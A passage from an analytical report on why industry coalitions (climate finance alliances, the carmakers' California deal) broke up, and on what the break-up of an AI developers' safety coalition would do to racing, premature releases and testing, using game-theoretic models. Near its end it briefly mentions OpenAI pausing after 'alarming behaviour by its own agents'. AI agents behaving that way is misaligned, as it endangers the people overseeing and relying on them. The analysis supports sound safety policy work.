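Legal risk best explains the insurers' departures. Munich Re cited this risk as its reason before the attorneys general sent their letter, and the UN's environment programme said the departing companies were mainly those with significant American business (ESG Today's *Insurers Exit Net Zero Insurance Alliance as U.S. Political Pressure Builds*). Exposure to American law should have mattered less if insurers had simply lost interest in climate policy. The asset managers show a similar pattern. The American firms T. Rowe Price and Wellington Management signed up their European and British entities to the relaunched initiative (Insurance Journal's *T. Rowe Among Signatories to Resurrected Net Zero Alliance*, 2026).

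The banks' departures are harder to explain because no bank gave an official reason for leaving, according to e-mc2.gr's *The world’s biggest climate finance coalition is in crisis*, and antitrust law had not changed between the 2022 inquiry and the 2024 departures. But the election made it more likely that the federal government would side with the states, as the Justice Department and the FTC later did in the coal case. A political change can therefore increase a company's legal risk without any new statute or judgment.

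Banks also had money at stake. Currency News' *Banks retreat from climate change commitments*, which emphasizes business reasons over political ones, points out that high energy prices had made oil and gas more profitable. European banks that cut their lending to the industry lost the business to other banks and private lenders. Loans to oil and gas companies reached a three-year high of $869 billion in 2024. The large American banks were still members for most of that year, so membership had evidently not stopped the lending.

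Political officials can also affect profits directly. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) reports that Texas once blacklisted BlackRock for its climate policies, but that the firm is back in favour with the state's Republican leaders as it invests in data centres and gas-fired power plants. A company facing a blacklist might leave an alliance to keep its customers even if its lawyers expected to win in court.

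Hartanto et al. found that share prices were consistent with both explanations, that banks left to avoid legal and political risk and that they left to save costs. The study covered 102 listed banks around the withdrawals between December 2024 and August 2025. On average, the banks that left saw no meaningful abnormal returns (price movements beyond what the wider market would predict), although American banks tended to do better than others. After several departures, the shares of banks that stayed fell. Hartanto et al. also conclude that investors saw membership as a burden once the alliance began losing credibility, which would give each remaining bank another reason to leave.

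### What members did after they left

Some members kept their own policies. When Swiss Re left the insurers' alliance, it said its commitment to its sustainability strategy was unchanged (Rives, 2023). Singapore's three large banks continued with their net-zero plans after the banks' alliance closed (Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap*).

Of the six largest American banks, Wells Fargo abandoned its 2050 goal and its interim targets for 2030. The other five still had theirs in about March 2025, only a few months after they left, according to Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. The Sierra Club, an environmental campaign group, already considered those targets too weak. *Green Hushing in the Financial Sector* (Peyton, 2025) raises the possibility that such exits do not mean a real retreat. Banks may instead be "green hushing", which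 means keeping climate policies but saying less about them. If so, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a target still affects lending decisions. Trellis' *With a key alliance in limbo, banks are risking 'zombie' net-zero targets* warns that targets could survive in name only.

There is better evidence on the lending of banks that joined than of banks that left. In *Business as Usual* (2024), Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez used European records of individual loans to study banks with net-zero commitments. The banks neither reduced credit to the sectors they had promised to decarbonise nor lent more to renewable energy projects. Their borrowers were no more likely than others to set climate targets or cut emissions. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects.

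Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2024) studied syndicated loans, which several banks make together, in *Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks’ Climate Commitments*. Banks had on average shifted away from high-emission industries, but those that signed climate commitments did not differ reliably from those that had not. Comparing only the signatories' lending before and after they signed would have made the shift look like an effect of the alliances, even though other banks were changing too.

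However, *Cross-border Green Lending* (Capera Romero and Artiga Gonzalez, 2025) found that banks made more green loans across borders after joining the alliance, mostly to advanced economies. This is consistent with the finding that credit to polluting industries held steady, since a bank can add green loans without cutting other loans.

If joining changed so little, the closure probably did little damage to the climate. But the banks are therefore a poor guide to what happens when a coalition that does restrain its members breaks up. Suppose four AI developers agree to test every new model for six weeks. The public loses nothing when the agreement ends if all four would test for that long anyway. But if two of them would test for only two weeks without it, each of their new models gets four fewer weeks of testing.

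### The carmakers' deal with California

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California's air regulator to meet stricter emission standards than the Trump administration wanted. The four companies had about 30 per cent of the American car market, according to the Institute of Continuing Legal Education (2020). By early September the Justice Department had opened an antitrust inquiry, as Ford and Honda confirmed to Fortune (2019).

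The inquiry centered on whether each company had negotiated separately with California or the four had first agreed among themselves on the deal's outlines. After several months, the Department concluded that the companies had not violated antitrust law, according to PYMNTS's *DOJ Drops Antitrust Probe of Auto Makers in CA Emissions Deal*, which relied on unnamed sources. The Department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without going to court.

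This case may also have been politically motivated. Davenport (2020), in *DOJ Drops Antitrust Probe Against Automakers That Sided With California*, described the inquiry as one of a series of "seemingly retributive" White House actions against California, which was resisting the administration's plan to relax national standards. The state's governor called the outcome a big loss for the president and his "weaponization of federal agencies" (The Japan Times, 2020).

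The four companies went further after the inquiry ended. In August 2020 they and Volvo signed binding agreements with California that covered cars up to the 2026 model year.

The carmakers' ability to pay for lawyers helps explain why their deal survived when GARM did not, but BlackRock and JPMorgan could pay for lawyers too. The carmakers also had more to gain from staying. They wanted predictable standards for cars they were already designing, and leaving would have drawn them back into the dispute between California and the federal government, whereas a bank could leave the climate alliance and keep the same targets.

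California's role probably mattered even more. A state regulator negotiated the standards and had its own power over which cars companies could sell there. The United Nations supported the climate alliances but did not regulate their members. AI developers could copy the carmakers by each signing a safety commitment with a public authority that has power over their models. They would need to avoid settling the terms with each other first, which is the conduct the Justice Department investigated.

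The Department issued no statement when it closed the inquiry, so companies planning similar deals could not read why this one had passed. In a letter to Congress, the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) later conceded that some of its earlier answers had referred to an ongoing investigation that had reportedly already ended.

### How far these cases apply to AI developers

Frontier developers are richer than GARM, so the cost of a lawsuit is less likely to close their coalition within days. But a small non-profit that runs their tests or sets their standards could be as vulnerable as GARM was. Members could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance to pay for its legal defence. The members would also have to want the non-profit to survive, because the World Federation of Advertisers gave up GARM for good even after a judge had ruled in its favour.

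A coalition of developers would also have far fewer members, so the first departure would do more harm. The banks' alliance lost 18 of nearly 150 members and could still have covered much of the world's banking. If OpenAI left a group of four, the other three would face a leading competitor that wasn't bound by their limits. But four chief executives can discuss a threat and agree on a response more easily than 150 can, and each knows that their company's departure might end the project. Developers may therefore hold out longer than the banks did.

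Frontier developers compete on how capable their models are, which a pause would directly limit. Advertisers, by contrast, do not mainly compete over where they place advertisements, and an insurer can follow a climate policy in one line of business while competing for customers in others. An antitrust claim against developers that agreed to pause would therefore be stronger than most of the claims against the climate alliances. A developer would also have more to gain by leaving the agreement, much as lenders that ignored climate targets picked up the oil and gas business that European banks had given up.

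American firms could keep their European entities in the asset managers' initiative because those entities run their own funds. A frontier developer usually trains one model for all its markets, so it could not let a European subsidiary accept a limit on training while the parent company in California ignored it. Joint work on test methods would be easier to separate.

Developers can see more of what their competitors do than banks can. OpenAI can test a new Claude model on the day Anthropic releases it, whereas a bank may wait a year for a rival's report on its lending. A developer that kept to a testing standard after the coalition ended would soon notice if a competitor released a less safe model, and could respond on its own. But it could not see a secret training run or a model used only for internal research, so this visibility would help preserve standards for released models much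 more than a pause on training.

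## How a break-up would change the race between developers

Unlike the end of the banks' climate alliance, the end of a safety coalition that had slowed its members would remove a real constraint on them. Each developer would again have to decide how much time it could spend on testing while its former partners worked on similar AI systems. Economists and AI researchers have modelled that decision, and most of their models predict more danger when companies race separately, though how much more depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

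### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

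A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team does not care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the runner-up lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s*. To win instead, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then roughly its expected payoff. It has no reason to do this as long as

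*s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e)*, or *s ≤ Δ/e*

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result. With more than two teams, the leader only has to consider its closest rival.

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. A and B can either compete or form a coalition that acts as one team with A's capability.

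| | Lead over the closest rival | Safety if enmity is 1 | Safety if enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B act as one team | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| A and B compete | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With enmity at 1, splitting the coalition raises the probability of disaster from 50 to 90 per cent, even though the developers' capabilities stay the same. The split may also increase enmity. Felstead argues that collaboration reduces hostility between developers, and a lawsuit in which former partners blame each other could increase it again.

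The result depends on which companies are in the coalition. If A had joined with C instead, ending their coalition would change nothing in the model, because B would be 0.1 behind A either way. A break-up is dangerous when it separates the leader from its closest rival. These are also the two companies whose cooperation a competition authority has most reason to question.

The three capabilities in the example also make a split look more harmful than it is on average. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the leader of three separate teams is on average 0.25 ahead, so the average risk of disaster is 75 per cent. If the top two always act as one, their average lead over the third is 0.5 and the risk is 50 per cent. A split therefore raises the risk by an average of 25 percentage points, compared with 40 in the example.

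### What the model assumes

The model is simple enough to solve because it leaves out much of the real industry:

- **One team wins everything.** Frontier developers have shared the market for years, and a company can earn money without leading. This makes the real pressure to cut safety weaker than in the model.
- **Each team chooses its safety level once.** Real companies can respond to each other's conduct.
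- **Precautions always cost speed.** A technique that makes a model both safer and more useful would not force a developer to choose.
- **Only the winner can cause a disaster.** In practice a careless developer in third place might cause one too, so the model may understate the danger of having many developers.
- **Nobody punishes carelessness.** There are no customers, courts or regulators.
- **Teams judge the risk correctly.** A company that underestimates the danger of its own methods would cut more.

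The example also assumes that A and B are no more capable together than A is alone. If pooling their work made them stronger, their lead over C would grow, and so would the loss from a split. The figures are not forecasts, but the main result, that a leader with a close rival has less room for caution, does not depend on the exact numbers.

### Knowledge that outlasts the coalition

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams with enmity 1:

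| What each team knows | Capabilities between 0 and 1 | Capabilities between 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

In the right-hand column, differences in capability matter more and a team gains less by skimping on precautions. A team that doesn't know where it stands is unlikely to change the result by cutting its safety a little, but one that knows a rival is just behind knows that a small cut could decide the race.

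Joint testing and shared research teach coalition members how capable their partners are. A court can send staff back to their own companies and divide the computers, but it can't make people forget what they learned. Armstrong and colleagues thought dividing a team would help only in very specific situations, and only if there were some way to ensure that the parts did not remember each other's capabilities.

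Cooperation may also have brought the members closer in capability. Suppose B learns enough from A to raise its capability from 0.9 to 0.98. When they separate, A's lead is only 0.02 and, with enmity at 1, its safety is also 0.02. The race is more dangerous than it was before they cooperated.

More sharing can reduce the danger while it lasts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) presents a model in which developers that publish every capability finding immediately slow down to the pace they would have chosen jointly, because none of them can get ahead. A developer that knows a rival is close is not tempted to cut corners if the rival will immediately receive its discoveries. Once the sharing stops, the former partners start a new race from nearly the same position, and each knows that the others are close.

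Uncertainty about a rival's progress is also dangerous. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites earlier research in which a competitor that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability, while one that learns it is far behind may give up. After a split, what former partners know about each other will go out of date, and a year later one may overestimate the other's progress. Public test results would correct that mistake, but close rivals would also learn from them that they are close.

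### Releasing a finished model too early

In the model above, developers cut precautions to build a powerful AI first. They can also build an AI carefully and then release it too soon.

Suppose developers A and B have each finished a new model that needs six more weeks of testing. In a coalition, both can wait, and customers who want a better model cannot get one from the other member. If the coalition ends, each has to worry that the other will launch immediately and sign customers they both want. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's listed before B's.

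| | B keeps testing | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps testing** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A releases now** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the same collective action problem as cutting safety spending. Each developer does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release and get 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both waited. An enforceable promise to wait removes the incentive to release, and a court that strikes down the promise restores it.

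A break-up could affect when companies release their models much sooner than it affects how they train them. A new training run takes months, but a company with a finished model may need only its managers' decision to release it. If an order to dissolve the coalition arrives in the second week of testing, both models could reach the public with four weeks of tests left.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that a first-mover advantage can cause companies to release AI prematurely, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. Former coalition members that have shared research may therefore be especially prone to premature release.

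Choi and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which companies wait too long because they hope to learn from a rival's experience. Suppose a developer that waits alone gets 2 in the table instead of 0, because it can watch its rival's model fail and fix its own. A would then prefer to wait if B released and to release if B waited, so one company would release first and the other would wait. That is safer than two early releases, but the public still bears the risk of the first one.

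Some experts expect developers to give in to the temptation to release early, though this is informed opinion rather than measurement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant predicted that market pressure would lead firms to release models even when they knew internally that severe harm was probable, and compared these firms to car and chemical companies.

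### How the prospect of a break-up weakens cooperation

Developers that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain cooperation without a court to enforce it, because each can punish the other for cheating. The threat of a lawsuit can weaken that cooperation before any judge has ruled.

Suppose A and B play the game in the table repeatedly. Each keeps testing until the other releases early, and after that both release early every time. Cooperation earns each company 3 per period instead of the 1 it would get otherwise, an extra 2 each time. A company that releases early in the first period gets 5 then and 1 in every later period, so it gains an extra 4, but only once.

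The companies value future payoffs less than present ones. If the discount factor is *δ*, a payoff of 10 in the next period is worth 10*δ* today. The extra 2 per period is then worth 2/(1 − *δ*) in total, and cooperating is at least as good as cheating when

*2/(1 − δ) ≥ 4*, or *δ ≥ 0.5*

At a discount factor of 0.7, the extra income from cooperation is worth about 6.7. That is well above 4, so both companies keep testing.

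If there is also a 30 per cent chance in each period that a court or an investigation dissolves the coalition, after which both companies earn 1 per period, cooperation survives into the next period with a probability of only 0.7. The effective discount factor is then 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The extra income is now worth about 3.9, and cheating is slightly more profitable. The coalition can fail because its members expect it to be dissolved, even if it would have won in court.

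The example is deliberately close to the threshold. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation would survive a dissolution risk of up to 44 per cent per period. The result also depends on the length of a period, which is the time members take to detect cheating. If they can detect it within a month, a 30 per cent risk of dissolution in that time is implausibly high. But if a secret training run can stay hidden for a year, a coalition facing a serious lawsuit might well have a 30 per cent risk of being dissolved in that time.

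Ending the coalition on a known date would do more damage than ending it on an uncertain one. In the last period, neither company can be punished later for releasing early, so both do. They then have no reason to cooperate in the period before that, and the same reasoning applies back to the present. In theory, a judge who announced in January that the coalition must end in June could end its members' restraint in January. An order that let them continue some valuable joint work, such as testing, would leave each with something to lose by releasing early.

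Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies would slow down without a contract. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that ends both companies' profits becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of that research. The companies race if the danger is small, but permanent racing is not an equilibrium if the danger is large, because each company has too much to lose. Lower discount rates favour restraint here too, and in a more general version of the model, the threat of future racing gives companies a reason to hold back now.

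At intermediate levels of danger, racing and restraint are both stable, because each company does what it expects the other to do. Breaking up a coalition could then start a race just by changing what the companies expect of each other.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Inspections therefore help companies that are trying to cooperate, although Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a single race more dangerous. A break-up could leave developers remembering how strong their rivals were but unable to check whether those rivals were still being careful.

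### How much more dangerous would the race be?

Gan tries to quantify the difference. His model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Developers divide their computing power between making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. The first to build the more advanced AI is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them hoped to gain.

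| Arrangement | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Common rule for three developers | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers race | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers race | 15 months | 81% |

The difference is large because a racing developer demands a much greater reduction in danger before it accepts a month's delay. Under the common rule, developers accept the delay if it cuts the accumulated danger by 0.25 per cent, which is how much they discount a month's wait. A developer racing against two others counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, so it requires three times the reduction, 0.75 per cent. The risk of losing the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points, bringing the total to about 8.3 per cent, 33 times the reduction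 required under the common rule.

The model also gives a rough estimate of the effect of a partial break-up, in which a court lets developers keep their joint safety work but strikes down their limits on speed. If three racing developers each put 25 per cent of their computing power into safety instead of 5, the risk falls from 75 to about 54 per cent. They lose part of the benefit because they also put more computing power into capability. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk is about 4 per cent. On these assumptions, keeping only the joint safety work preserves less than a third of the reduction in risk.

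A developer that kept to the old limits by itself would achieve little more. Gan finds that the developer's two rivals would cut the share of computing power they use for capability from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk would fall to 57 per cent, but this fall would be only 27 per cent as large as under the common rule.

These results depend heavily on the assumed 75 per cent risk for three racing developers, which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents as the upper end of a range. If the risk is 25 per cent, the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, so a break-up adds 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of only 5 to 10 per cent. His model also leaves out income from customers during the race and assumes that each developer keeps a constant research share.

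Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, use a different model and also conclude that more competitors make the race riskier. Splitting the same pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources from safety to speed. When there are more than a certain number of companies, they race even though each expects to lose from reaching artificial general intelligence. Dziuda explains in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

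The model gives more reason for hope about a company acting alone. If the company can convince its rivals that it will invest more in safety and move more slowly, they should slow down too. But a former coalition member's word may not be enough to convince them, especially if it has just followed legal advice to abandon a promise.

### How people and companies respond to rivals

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some support to the idea that people take risks when they fear losing. Participants played in pairs for at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices increased the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied, to a maximum of 10, 60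 or 90 per cent.

Players were not significantly more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, though the researchers had expected them to be. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In a later analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

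These later findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after their original predictions had failed. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. The participants were individuals playing for themselves, not companies with boards and safety teams. Still, the results suggest that one careless release soon after a break-up could lead other developers to do the same.

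Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, published in February 2026, no longer contained that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

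Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). This reasoning is similar to that in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team can take precautions without losing the race only if it is far enough ahead of its rivals.

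Critics saw Anthropic's change to its safety policy as a broken promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider developers' safety commitments worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change at Anthropic, replies that the policy had always included a warning that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It accepts, however, that Anthropic had let people believe the commitments were binding.

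No coalition had broken up before Anthropic changed its policy, so the episode is not evidence of what a break-up would do. A company may also blame its competitors for a decision it wanted to make anyway. But if Anthropic's explanation is sincere, at least one leading developer decides how careful to be partly by how close its rivals are. Some observers thought Anthropic was ahead when it delayed a training run by itself later that year, which fits this explanation. OpenAI's pause in the summer fits less well, because it followed alarming behaviour by its own agents and had no obvious connection with a lead. That pause suggests that a visible danger may persuade a company to stop even when its rivals are close.

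### When competition makes AI safer

In the models, safety is mostly a cost, but it can help a company sell its products. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that pressure to release new AI models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools, which make a model behave as its developers intend. A company that cannot control its model will struggle to sell it to a bank. Amodei has long hoped for a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety, but by September 2026 he thought this was no longer enough without a slowdown as well.

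Competition also has theoretical support. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue that competition can help with alignment even if no developer can build a perfectly aligned model. A coalition that made its members' models more alike might weaken this benefit, and a break-up might restore it.

In the release game, customers can remove the conflict if they care enough about testing. Suppose they distrust untested models, so a developer that releases alone earns 2 instead of 5. Suppose also that many of them wait for the tested product, so a developer that tests alone earns 2 instead of 0. Each developer then does better by testing, whatever its rival does, so the coalition's promise is unnecessary.

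Customers will reward testing for faults that affect them, but they have little reason to pay for protecting strangers. A break-up could therefore make products more reliable while increasing the risk of a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence that developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term, so it's uncertain how much protection a coalition would have provided.

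### One blind spot or several

If all members of a coalition rely on the same test, a danger that the test misses will get past all of them. Suppose three developers have models with the same hidden fault, any one testing method has an 80 per cent chance of finding it, and different developers' methods fail independently.

| Arrangement | At least one faulty model passes | All three pass |
|---|---|---|
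| Each developer tests its own model by its own method | 49% | 0.8% |
| All three use one common method | 20% | 20% |
| All three methods test every model | 0.8% | 0.8% |

A common method makes it much more likely that all three models fail together. A common method is still safer than separate testing if one faulty model is enough to cause a catastrophe, because separate testing creates three chances to miss a fault. Cross-testing is safer than both. Felstead lists avoiding blind spots unique to one developer as one of the benefits of cross-testing.

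The effect of a break-up here depends on how the coalition works. If it has replaced its members' own methods with one standard test, a break-up restores some useful variety. If the members have kept their own methods and applied them to each other's models, a break-up increases the chance of a faulty release from 0.8 per cent to 49 per cent in this example. The difference would be smaller in practice because real methods overlap, since developers learn from the same published research and may overlook the same things.

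### Outsiders who catch up

A coalition can also lose its lead if its members stop improving their models. In the earlier example, A and B have a joint capability of 1.0 and C has 0.5. If A and B stop improving their models while C gains 0.1 a month, C reaches 0.9 after four months. The coalition's lead is then only 0.1, which, with enmity at 1, allows it no more safety than A could have had by competing with B from the start. If the coalition breaks up at that point, A has two close rivals instead of one.

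Felstead quotes Anthropic's warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets "the least cautious actors catch up technologically". For the same reason, Anthropic says a worthwhile pause would have to include several well-resourced developers in more than one country. Amodei claims American developers could coordinate their pace to gain time for safety work without losing the country's lead, but that depends on how far ahead they are and how fast foreign developers can catch up.

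This objection applies to a coalition that slows down, not to one that only tests models or exchanges warnings. It is also weaker if the members use the pause for productive research. Four months of work might produce precautions that slow development less, so a smaller lead would be enough to stay safe. A and B could also agree in advance to resume when C comes within a certain distance of them, although C would then partly control the length of the pause.

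C might also stop once it catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that is behind always races to catch up. This adds no risk while the leader waits, because the danger depends on the most advanced company. When the two are level, a high enough risk of disaster gives both a reason to pause. But C would pause only if it noticed the danger and expected to suffer from it. If it thought A and B were exaggerating the danger, it would keep going.
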